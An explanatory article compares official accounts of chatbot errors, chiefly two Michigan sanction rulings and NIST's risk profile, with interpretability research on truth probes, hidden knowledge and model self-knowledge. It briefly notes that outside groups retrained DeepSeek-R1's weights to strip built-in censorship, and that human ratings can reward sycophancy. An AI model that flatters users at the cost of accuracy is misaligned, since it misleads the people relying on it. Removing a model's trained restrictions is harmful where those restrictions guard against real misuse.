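# How courts and regulators explain language model errors, compared with what interpretability research finds

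## How a language model answers, and how researchers look inside it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google Gemini run on these models. They answer many questions correctly, but they also present false or invented statements as fact. These statements are commonly called hallucinations. Lawyers have cited hallucinated cases in court, and businesses have had to answer for what their chatbots told customers. Courts, regulators and professional bodies therefore deal with these errors regularly, and some now explain in official texts why the errors happen.

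One such explanation comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In its July 2024 profile of generative AI risks, NIST calls hallucinations "confabulations" and describes them as "a natural result of the way generative models are designed". It reasons that the models produce outputs resembling the statistical distribution of their training data, for example by predicting the next word, and adds that the same process can produce accurate text. This is correct, but it makes the explanation hard to test, because nobody can use it to predict which answers will be wrong or to tell whether anything inside the model differs when they are. Finding that out requires examining what the model computes while it answers, which is what interpretability researchers do.

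### Official explanations and folk theories

People who use a system without knowing how it works tend to make up an explanation of it. Technology researchers call this a folk theory, a term from cognitive science. *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), an early study of folk theories, interviewed 40 Facebook users about the software that selects posts for their News Feed and collected ten folk theories of how it chose. *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018) interviewed 28 social media users and describes folk theories as intuitive, informal, often fragmentary, and aimed more at usefulness than at provable correctness. For example, a user's belief that commenting on a friend's posts brings up more of them is a good enough theory if acting on it works, even if the software actually works differently.

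People now have folk theories about chatbots as well. In *Into the black box* (2026), Li, Kim and Lou ran focus groups and found that people form these theories by interpreting terms like "machine learning", trying chatbots out and comparing them with familiar objects. The theories vary widely. In an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults, analysed in *How do people think AI works?* (2026), 45% thought that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database and 28% thought that it guesses the next words.

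Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that judges and regulators can hold folk theories, because "folk" refers to the mode of explanation, not the speaker's sophistication. Researchers and policymakers can hold informal accounts alongside technical ones. A phrase such as "stochastic parrots" or "a blurry JPEG of the web" starts out as part of a limited argument, and other people then use it as a general account of what these systems are. Lin finds traces of this in publishers' rules. The Association for Psychological Science, for instance, warns authors that language models can generate text that is linguistically but not scientifically plausible. Lin objects that this treats linguistic and scientific plausibility as opposites, when accuracy depends on the prompt, the tools and the checking. The objection seems a little harsh, since the warning says only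 that models can produce such text, but the general point holds.

A folk theory is an informal account of how a system works that people hold and act on without having tested it. It may still be true. An official explanation is a statement by a court, regulator or professional body of why language models err. Whether it counts as a folk theory depends on the evidence for it. NIST links its passage to research papers, so its explanation has some testing behind it, though the tests may not cover every part of the claim. A judge who repeats a description from general reading, without checking it against experiments, is closer to holding a folk theory, as the Facebook users did.

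### From question to answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, to finish the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly answered "Austin".

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates them. Within a layer, a component called attention moves information between token positions, so the list at the word "is" can carry information about Dallas. Another component works on each position separately. The numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model examined in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*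 (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers for every token position.

From the numbers at the final position the model calculates a score z for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the "temperature", a setting that the chatbot's operator chooses. Suppose only three tokens are possible, with invented scores of 4 for "Austin", 2 for "Houston" and 1 for "Dallas". At T = 1 their probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. At T = 2 they are 63%, 23% and 14%. The software then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds that token to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next one.

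With sampling at T = 1, this hypothetical model would name the wrong city about once in six attempts, even though it gives the right one a clearly higher probability. It would not make this error if the software always chose the most probable token. Lin treats the difference between the distribution a model has learned and the samples people see as basic. An official explanation that refers to "the model's prediction" can blur the two, although errors in the distribution and errors from sampling need different remedies.

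Whatever the model has picked up from its training text is stored in its weights, the fixed numbers it uses to calculate the activations. It does not look up answers in a database, as the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) explains to English judges. Many products add retrieval, in which separate software fetches documents and puts them into the prompt for the model to answer from. Lin cites a test on which retrieval improved the factual accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 by 32.6% to 49%, with no change to the model. A claim about why "chatbots" err may therefore be true of a model without retrieval but not of the product that a lawyer or a customer uses.

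### The training goal and the computation

Developers train a chatbot's model in stages. In pretraining, they run it over a large collection of text, have it predict each next token, and adjust the weights to reduce a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the invented example at T = 1, the penalty is 0.17 if the text continues with "Austin" and 3.2 if it continues with "Dallas". The penalty measures only agreement with the text, so a false sentence in the collection counts as much as a true one of the same length. Official explanations that point to next-word prediction are correct about this part of training.

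But the penalty applies only to the model's output and doesn't specify how the model should produce it. Lindsey and colleagues compare training to evolution, which follows simple principles but has produced very intricate organisms. In the Dallas example, where the model could have memorised a similar sentence, they found an intermediate step that represented Texas. The model combined this with "capital" to reach Austin, while a more direct shortcut ran alongside.

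*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that a model planned its rhymes in advance. The researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations already represented candidate rhymes such as "rabbit", and it then wrote the line to end with that word. They had expected it to improvise word by word and find a rhyme at the end. Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

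So a model trained to predict one token at a time can compute things about words well ahead. Similarly, a model can compute whether a statement is true even if its training goal ignores truth, since this could help it predict the many texts whose writers got their facts right. The training goal alone doesn't show whether a model does this, so researchers try to find out through experiments on "truth directions" in the activations.

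These findings have limits. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying picture of how the model worked for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Their method traces a more readable but imperfect substitute for the model, so they then check the results on the model itself. They also work for the company that sells the model. They present their cases as evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, and make no claim about how common it is.

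Post-training follows pretraining and turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on instructions paired with good answers. They also commonly ask people to compare answers, then train the model towards the ones people preferred, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lin stresses that both steps change the weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding a filter on top. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 is censored both by filters and in its weights. In the official app, server-side filters interrupt some answers on politically sensitive topics. Other groups have downloaded the weights and retrained the model to answer such questions while preserving its ability to reason.

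Post-training can make errors more or less likely. It can teach abstention, meaning that the model declines to answer, for example by replying that it does not know. Anthropic reports that its Claude models often do this, though imperfectly, as a result of training against hallucination. Human ratings can also reward sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. "It only predicts the next word" fairly describes pretraining, but as an explanation of a finished chatbot's false answer it omits post-training, which developers use partly to change how the chatbot handles questions it cannot answer.

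### Asking, probing and intervening

Behaviour is the easiest evidence to collect. Researchers ask a model questions, count the errors, and have it rate its confidence in each answer. They can then measure calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. This method works on any chatbot, including those whose makers keep the weights secret, but it is weaker evidence of how the model produces its answers. A model's description of its own workings is generated text, and it can be wrong like any other output. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described the school method of carrying the one. In its activations, the researchers found two calculations running in parallel, one for the approximate size of the sum and one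 for the last digit.

A probe avoids asking. It is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as truth, from a model's activations. The usual version is linear:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations at one position in one layer, w is a list of coefficients of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The sigmoid turns w·h + b into p, a value between 0 and 1. Researchers take statements they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", run each through the model and record h at the last token. They then adjust w and b until p is high for the true statements and low for the false ones, and test the probe on statements they had held back.

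Suppose h has two activations instead of 4,096, a true statement produces h = (2, 1), and a false one produces h = (0, 1). Suppose also that training gives w = (2, −1) and b = −1. For the true statement, w·h + b = 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, and p = 0.88. For the false one, w·h + b = 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, and p = 0.12. The probe separates the two statements, and the direction of w is a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. Poulis and colleagues leave out b and subtract the average activation from h, which gives the same result in this example, where the average is (1, 1).

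Being able to decode this information from the model does not show that the model uses it when it answers. Suppose the next layer uses only the second activation, which is 1 for both the true statement and the false one. Everything the model does from there on is then identical for the two statements, even though the probe still distinguishes them. The researchers' software does the multiplication by w, and the model may contain nothing like it.

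A probe may also have learned to detect something other than truth. Poulis and colleagues trained one on plain statements about cities, and it was almost perfect on such statements from the fourth layer on. But in layers 4 to 10 it marked true sentences containing "not" as false and false ones as true. If a probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick out.

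To find out what a model uses, researchers intervene by changing its activations and checking whether the output changes. In the two-number example, they would change the first activation from 2 to 0. If the answer stayed the same, the probe would have found something that plays no part in that answer. Lindsey and colleagues did this with the Dallas sentence. When they replaced the activations that represented Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a probe's score because it shows that the intermediate step helps produce the answer. But the result applies to one prompt in one model, and the researchers sometimes had to change the activations more than usual to get an effect, especially when the replacement was not a US state.

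Probes and interventions both need access to a model's internals. Poulis and colleagues used four open models from the Llama and Gemma families, the largest with about nine billion weights, and Lindsey and colleagues used a model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The chatbots in court cases are usually other products, and often the record does not identify the version. How much this matters depends on what the court or regulator claims. One well-tested model that does a certain thing is enough to refute a court's statement that language models cannot do it. A single model is not much help in judging a regulator's claim that chatbots often fail in a certain way, and error counts on the products people use are better evidence than anything from inside a small model.

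Any official explanation can be tested by asking what mechanism it gives, whether that mechanism is what happens in the model, and whether the legal result depends on it. The mechanism in NIST's sentence is imitation of the statistics of the training data. This describes pretraining accurately, but it leaves out post-training and does not explain why a model errs in some cases and not others. NIST advises organisations to watch for confabulated content, particularly where a system feeds into consequential decisions such as medical ones. This advice does not depend on the mechanism, only on the fact that models sometimes state falsehoods confidently and users believe them.

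## The Michigan ruling that a chatbot has no way of knowing what is true

In July 2025 a federal judge in Michigan explained why a chatbot cannot tell its true sentences from its false ones. Two companies, Seither & Cherry Quad Cities and AP Electric, were suing Oakland Automation in related cases. Their lawyers had filed briefs that cited real cases but included invented quotations from them or misdescribed what the courts had decided. Judge F. Kay Behm of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ordered the lawyers to pay $1,485 to cover the other side's costs of dealing with the errors (*Consolidated Opinion and Order Imposing Sanctions for Use of Artificial Intelligence (“AI”)*, 2025).

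The penalty rests on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires lawyers to read the authorities they cite. Behm did not find that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, but good faith is no defence under the rule. She also warned that if better tools cite only real cases, a lawyer or judge may recognise a case's name and assume that the quotation is accurate, whereas an unfamiliar name might prompt a closer look.

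The judge wrote that chatbots are designed to "mimic patterns of words, probabilistically". She attributed their correct answers to the training data, which contain many true statements. She called chatbots "word guessers" and wrote that a model that produces a sentence about a case's holding (what the court decided on the law) has "no way of 'knowing'" whether the sentence is true.

Behm's source was *A Very Gentle Introduction to Large Language Models Without the Hype*, an online primer by Mark Riedl, a professor of computing at Georgia Tech. In an example she took from it, a model will tend to state that the Earth is round, because most text does, but in the right context it will state the opposite, because the internet also contains text about a flat Earth. The opinion therefore relies on an expert's explanation, but it is close to a folk theory on whether models register that a statement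 is true, because it cites no experiment on that point.

She claims that models are built to predict words, that they are right only because their training data often are, and that they have no internal access to truth. (Another Michigan ruling raises the separate question of whether a model can judge the limits of its own knowledge.) Like NIST's explanation, the first claim is correct for pretraining but leaves out post-training. The other two claims need more evidence.

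### Right because the data are right

Two years before the ruling, Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, tested the flat-Earth example on OPT-6.7b, an open model from Facebook with 6.7 billion weights. They calculated the probability the model assigned to whole sentences. "The Earth is flat" was about 18,000 times more probable than "The world is round and rotates". Length explains part of this gap, because a sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every extra token lowers it. But "The Earth is flat like a pancake", which is longer than the true sentence, was still 13 times more probable.

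So far this fits Behm's account. People have presumably written "the Earth is flat" many times, if only to deny it, and the model had learned that the words go together. But Azaria and Mitchell also used a probe to read the model's activations, and it gave the flat-Earth sentence a 3% chance of being true, the pancake version 1% and the true sentence 62%. A few hand-picked sentences prove little, but they show that a model can give a falsehood a relatively high probability and still compute something that marks it as false.

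*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compared truth and probability on much larger sets of sentences, using Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. For sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", the correlation between the two was 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the same sentences with "not" inserted, it was −0.63, so the false ones tended to be more probable. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives France a higher probability than any other country.

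Behm is therefore right that the training text strongly shapes what a model writes, and that a common association can lead it to write something false. She goes too far if she means that a model is right only when someone has already written down the answer. The model that got from Dallas to Austin combined two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas.

### Reading truth from the activations

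Azaria and Mitchell tested whether a model has any internal access to truth, using 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They trained a probe, a small neural network, on the model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about the test topic. At the best layer, the probe labelled 71% of the sentences correctly for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Meta's LLaMA2-7b, where guessing gives 50%. OPT-6.7b itself got 54% right when it was shown a few labelled examples and then asked directly.

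But Behm's claim concerns sentences that the model writes itself, and the probe did worse on those. The researchers had OPT-6.7b write 245 factual sentences, which three people then checked. The probe classified at most 64% of them correctly. Accuracy rose to 71% when the researchers used some of the sentences to choose a better cut-off between "true" and "false" and tested the probe on the rest.

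A model can write a sentence that its own activations mark as false. Azaria and Mitchell's main explanation is that it writes one token at a time and cannot take any back. "Pluto is the smallest" is a plausible opening, because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but few true sentences begin that way. When they gave GPT-4 this opening, it called Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, though Pluto is the second largest.

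A probe like theirs may have learned something that merely accompanies truth. Marks and Tegmark tried to exclude this by using only simple, uncontroversial statements and a simpler probe. They averaged the activations over the true statements (μ⁺) and over the false ones (μ⁻), and subtracted:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The result, θ, is a truth direction, equal to the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, with 13 and 70 billion weights, directions learned on one topic often worked on another. For instance, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" sorted correct from incorrect Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy. The researchers also trained a probe to separate likely from unlikely text. It did worse than chance on sets of statements in which the false ones were the more likely text,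 so likelihood alone cannot explain the truth probes' accuracy.

They then intervened. They gave the model two labelled examples and a new statement about a Spanish word, ending with "This statement is:", and recorded D, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". For false statements, they added θ to the activations at the end of the statement and measured D again. The effect is

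effect = (D_changed − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D_true and D_false are the averages for true and false statements without any intervention. An effect of 0 means that nothing happened. An effect of 1 means that the model now labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. Suppose D_true is 0.8 and D_false is −0.6. If the intervention raises D for the false statements to 0.59, the effect is 1.19 / 1.4 = 0.85.

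The researchers obtained an effect of 0.85 with LLaMA-2-13B, using a direction from sentences about cities with and without "not". Subtracting θ from true statements, to make the model label them "FALSE", had an effect of 0.97. These results are strong because a direction learned from sentences about cities changed how the model labeled statements about Spanish vocabulary, and they show that the model uses what the direction picks out.

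It is less clear exactly what the direction represents. The direction that Marks and Tegmark derived from likely and unlikely text also changed the 13-billion-parameter model's verdicts, with effects of 0.70 and 0.54. They suspect this happened because truth and probability are so closely correlated in the Spanish sentences, but they list it as an open question. They also say that "true" and "commonly believed" cannot be distinguished using simple, uncontroversial statements. This matters for the ruling because a model that tracked only what people commonly believe would fit Behm's account fairly well.

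### Right answers that a model does not give

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested models in conditions closer to ordinary use. They had four models from the Mistral and Llama 3 families, with seven or eight billion weights, answer ten sets of questions and tasks in their own words. They looked for signs of error at different points in each response and found the strongest signs at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city".

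Each method's score is its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, a probe at the end of Mistral-7b-instruct's response scored 0.71, and a probe on the answer itself scored 0.85. The best method based on the model's output probabilities scored 0.75, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74. For Llama 3, the probe's lead over the output probabilities was much smaller, 0.83 against 0.79.

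Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This made little difference on questions the model usually answered correctly. On questions where it was mostly wrong but sometimes right, or split between a right and a wrong answer, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. They suggest that mechanisms in the model that favour likely wording may override those that favour truth, though they did not test this.

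Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the idea a definition. For each question they take every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and count how often a scoring method puts the correct one higher:

K = (pairs in the right order) / (all pairs)

If a score based on activations gives a higher K than every score based on the model's output, the researchers say the model has "hidden knowledge". Their example asks which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. The question is harder than it looks because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The researchers scored six answers for Google's Gemma-2-9B, two right ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong, which gives eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Gemma's output probabilities ordered three pairs correctly, so K = 0.375. Asking Gemma whether each answer was true gave K = 0.625. A probe of its activations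 ordered all eight pairs correctly, so K = 1, even though Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

In the full test, Gemma, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B answered roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. The probe beat every output-based score for each model and each type of question. Its lead averaged 40%, ranging from 57% for Gemma to 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

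The word "knowledge" overstates some of these results, because K measures only whether the right answer ranks above the wrong ones. In the Volvo example, the probe gave the right answer, "Volvo Buses", a score of 0.465, so an error detector with the usual cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected it along with every other answer. The practical gain was also modest. Letting the probe pick from the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

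### Where truth directions fail

The best-known objection comes from *Still no lie detector for language models*, in which the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on sentences containing "not". Marks and Tegmark offer a likely reason. A probe may have learned to detect close association, such as that between Paris and France, rather than truth. This works on plain sentences like "Paris is in France", where the associated pair is the true one. It gives the wrong result for "Paris is not in France", which is false even though the pair is just as closely associated. Training on both kinds of sentence reduces the problem.

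The probe that Poulis and colleagues tested in April 2026 made this mistake only in the early layers. To find out why, they compared a direction that reverses when a sentence contains "not" with one that stays the same. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the stable one for about 10%. By layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the stable direction accounted for more. So the model seems to work out the effect of "not" over successive layers, and researchers who look at too early a layer find only the association. This answers much of the objection about negation, at least for short factual sentences.

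Their other results are stronger evidence against a general truth direction. They tested sentences that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five. One trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the information was present, but in a different direction. In arithmetic, probes did well on sums with one operation and poorly on those with three. Putting "Is the following correct?" in front of a simple factual sentence also turned the truth direction almost at a right angle to the one they had found without the question.

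Orgad and colleagues had seen something similar. Their probes seemed to carry over from one task to another, but nearly all of this transfer disappeared once they subtracted what could be predicted from the output probabilities alone. The remaining transfer was mostly between similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions. They concluded that models have several truth signals, each tied to a skill, and no universal one.

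In September 2026, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli questioned whether the knowledge is hidden at all in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. The conclusion followed in half of them. The model answered "YES" every time, so it was right exactly half the time, yet a probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96.

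But the researchers found most of the same information in the model's output. They took the score the model gave to "YES" and subtracted the score for "NO". This margin was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. The model answers "YES" whenever the margin is above 0, and in this test it was above 0 for all 1,200 problems. When the researchers moved the cut-off to about 2.9, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%, without any use of the activations. In larger models the probe had almost no advantage left:

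| Model | Accuracy when asked | AUC of the output margin | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

(The largest model did worse than the middle one because 113 of its replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO".)

This result counts against hidden knowledge, but it does not support Behm, because if the information reaches the output scores, the model has some information about what is true. A misplaced cut-off also does not explain what Gekhman and colleagues found, because they compared only the order of the answers, and adding the same amount to every margin does not change that order.

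A second finding by Villuri and colleagues is a more serious problem for the probes. When models wrote conclusions instead of judging them, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness better than the probes did. For the four-billion-parameter model, the text features had an AUC of 0.95 and the probes 0.82 under the stricter marking. These models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot from the text alone. Wrong answers to quiz questions rarely look so different from right ones, so this does not overturn the TriviaQA results. But a probe used on free-form answers may be detecting their appearance, and researchers have to rule this out before they credit the model with a sense of truth.

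Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues tried to do that in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (November 2026). They added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained the probe to detect whether the added word was correct. Right and wrong answers each got "True" half the time, so the probe could not rely on an answer's length or style alone. They trained only on TriviaQA, using three models with two to three billion weights, and then tested on two other question sets. The AUC was between 0.68 and 0.74 on HaluEval, and between 0.57 and 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things.

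These probes beat the usual kind, trained directly on right and wrong answers, in five of six tests on new questions. So some of the signal carries over between sets of factual questions, though 0.57 is not far above guessing. The researchers also do not rule out another explanation. Their best probes were small neural networks, which can combine two clues, so one could learn that "True" usually fits short answers and "False" usually fits long ones. It would then still be relying on the answer's appearance.

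"No way of knowing" is wrong as a general statement about language models. Several models compute information that separates true from false statements about simple facts, and in Marks and Tegmark's experiments this information affects whether the model labels a statement true or false. It is still unclear how broadly this applies. The evidence so far suggests several overlapping signals that work best on short factual statements, and researchers disagree about how much information these provide beyond the model's output probabilities. Most of the tests used models with fewer than ten billion weights. In the LLaMA-2 family, truth directions were more general in larger models, which makes it more likely, but does not show, that today's much larger chatbots have them too.

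### What would count as a belief

Behm put "knowing" in quotation marks, and a defender of the ruling could accept every experiment above and still say that a model knows nothing. A thermometer carries information about temperature, but nobody thinks it has beliefs about the weather. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for treating something inside a model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

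Accuracy means that the model's internal state matches the facts in cases where one would expect the model to get them right. Models do fairly well on capitals and quiz questions. But accuracy is not enough, because a state can match the facts on one set of test sentences and fail on another, as the negation results showed.

Coherence means that the states fit together logically, so if the state for "Paris is in France" indicates true, the state for "Paris is not in France" should indicate false. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe trained on plain sentences fails this test in the early layers and passes it in the middle ones. Coherence is not enough either, because Herrmann and Levinstein expect many different structures inside a model to pass such a test.

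Herrmann and Levinstein use "uniformity" to mean that a model represents truth in the same way across subjects. A uniform representation would let researchers train a probe on one subject and use it to read the model's beliefs about another. The evidence is weakest for uniformity, given the trouble with counting, arithmetic and changes of wording. But they treat uniformity as a matter of degree and expect real models to fall somewhere in the middle.

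Finally, the model has to use the state to produce its output. Marks and Tegmark's interventions are good evidence that a model does this when it labels a statement "TRUE" or "FALSE", but weaker evidence that it does so when it writes a paragraph. The Volvo example is evidence against such use, since the information that ranked "Volvo Buses" first seems to have had little influence on what Gemma wrote.

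By these standards, models have something that partly qualifies as belief about simple facts, and much less elsewhere. Not every philosopher would accept these standards. Herrmann and Levinstein note that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation, and on some of them a model's behaviour would decide whether it has beliefs. Behm's claim doesn't depend on this debate. If a model had "no way" of telling a true sentence from a false one, a probe could not read that information from it, but for simple facts a probe can.

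### Whether any of this applies to a holding

Behm's sentence was about a case's holding, and none of these experiments tested a model on holdings. There are reasons to expect a weaker signal for holdings than for capital cities. Marks and Tegmark chose undisputed statements, but lawyers often argue about what a court held. Many opinions are also obscure, which makes them more like the questions in PopQA, where the probes performed closest to chance. Stating a holding correctly can also require combining the facts, the legal question and the outcome, and truth directions became unreliable when a sentence required several steps. A probe trained on quiz questions may therefore be of little use on legal ones. Orgad and colleagues think that probes trained for a single field could be valuable in law, but they did not build one.

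Behm may well be right, or nearly right, about holdings, even though her reason is too general. Her practical point is even more likely to be right, because the lawyers saw only the chatbot's text. Even if the model had computed that a quotation was false, they might not have seen any sign of it unless someone had built the product to read that signal and display it.

Researchers could test the claim directly by writing true and false one-sentence statements of case holdings in closely matched wording, then training a probe on some areas of law and testing it on others. They would also have to compare the probe with the model's output probabilities and with a classifier that sees only the wording. Invented quotations, the actual problem in *Seither*, would be an easier place to start, because people can argue about what a case stands for but can check whether the quoted words are in the opinion.

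## The Michigan ruling that language models cannot assess their own thinking

On 2 December 2025, four months after her ruling on invented quotations, Judge Behm made another claim about language models in *Jarrus v. Governor of Michigan*. Michael Jarrus and his mother were suing without a lawyer, and a magistrate judge had warned them about generative AI and told them that each AI citation might cost them $200. Their written objection to the warning contained the phrase "Here's the revised Paragraph 2", evidently left over from a chatbot's reply. The cases it cited were real, but Behm found that three citations misrepresented what the courts had decided.

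She fined them $300 each, which comes to $200 per citation. Both had qualified to sue without paying court fees, but she reasoned that Jarrus could afford at least $20 a month because he was spending about that much on ChatGPT Plus. *If You Can Afford ChatGPT, You Can Afford Sanctions for Filing Motions*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reprints much of the opinion. The court refused to reconsider the fines in January 2026, according to Mealey's *Judge Won’t Reconsider Sanctions For Pro Se Plaintiffs’ Misuse Of AI* (2026).

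Behm wrote that language models "do not perform the metacognitive processes" that a person needs to comply with Rule 11. In her account, a model that overstates a holding is "just piecing together a plausible-looking sentence", not making a mistake in reasoning. She had denied in July that a model can tell whether a sentence is true, and here she denied that it can monitor its own thinking. These are different abilities, since a model could represent that Paris is in France and still have no signal that it is about to guess.

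### Rule 11 and the essay behind the ruling

Rule 11 requires lawyers and people who represent themselves to make a reasonable inquiry before filing a document. By filing, they certify that, to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief," the document has a proper purpose, its factual claims have or will probably have evidence behind them, and its legal arguments rest on existing law or a nonfrivolous argument for changing it. Courts judge the inquiry by an objective standard. Michigan's state courts have a similar rule. ICLE (2026), a legal education provider, describes a case in which the state court of appeals found that a lawyer had broken that rule by repeatedly submitting authorities fabricated by AI.

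The part about changing the law explains why Behm brought up thinking at all. A litigant may argue that a court should extend an old holding to a new situation, and she allowed that someone who overstates a holding might be able to reason their way to such an argument. To do this honestly, they have to know where the precedent stops and their own argument starts. She did not believe that a chatbot keeps track of this. (She also wrote that models do not reason as litigants must, a claim that needs testing against what models did in 2026.)

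For support, she quoted a sentence saying that language models emulate the communicative function of language, not the separate process of thinking. It comes from "Large language mistake", an essay by Benjamin Riley in The Verge. The Verge congratulated Riley on the citation in *Large language mistake, legal edition*. Futurism's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent* introduces him as the founder of Cognitive Resonance. In a passage reprinted in beSpacific's *Large language mistake*, Riley describes chatbots as models of language at their core. He then uses neuroscience to argue that human thinking is largely independent of language, so better language modelling gives little reason to expect intelligence.

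This is weaker support than Behm had in July, when she relied on a computing professor's primer, because the neuroscience is about human brains. Evidence that people use different brain networks for thought and speech doesn't show that a network trained on text computes only language, just as the training goal did not settle whether it computes truth. rollofthedice2 makes a similar objection in *The Larger Language Mistake* to Riley's use of studies of humans. The quoted sentence also doesn't mention metacognition, which Behm seems to have added herself. Her claim is a folk theory because she cites no test of it.

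### A version of the claim that can be tested

Psychologists call the assessment of one's own mental performance "metacognition". They commonly divide it into monitoring (judging how well one is doing) and control (acting on that judgement). A student who notices that she can't remember a date is monitoring, and she exercises control if she then leaves the answer blank.

Researchers can test a language model for both monitoring and control without deciding whether it is conscious or has thoughts. To test monitoring, they check whether a signal inside the model separates the questions it can answer from the ones it can't. To test control, they change this signal and see whether the model becomes more or less likely to answer. Behm is right if models fail both tests. If they pass, the remaining question is how good the signal is.

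A signal that marks a question as hard may not reflect the model's own abilities, because some questions, such as one about an obscure village, are hard for nearly everyone. To count as monitoring in the full sense, the signal has to track what this particular model can do.

### Predicting success before answering

Three years before *Jarrus*, researchers at Anthropic ran the classic tests on models with up to 52 billion weights, reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell sharply, and the 52-billion-weight model picked that option too rarely. So a model could rank the options well against one another and still be poor at detecting that none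 of them was right.

They then trained models to predict their own success. For each quiz question they sampled 30 answers and counted the correct ones. They added an extra output to the model, which reads a question and gives a probability p that the model knows the answer. If 20 of the 30 answers were correct, the training penalty for that question was

penalty = −(20/30) log p − (10/30) log(1 − p)

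which is lowest at p = 2/3, the model's actual success rate. After training, they tested the predictions on new questions and on other kinds of task. The scores below are AUCs for telling the questions a model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong.

| Task | Trained on quiz questions only | Trained on every task except maths word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz questions | 0.864 | 0.873 |
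| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The predictor trained on quiz questions did well on other quiz questions and on arithmetic. On other tasks it did much worse, and its probabilities were often too low. On the last-word task it gave low probabilities to almost everything.

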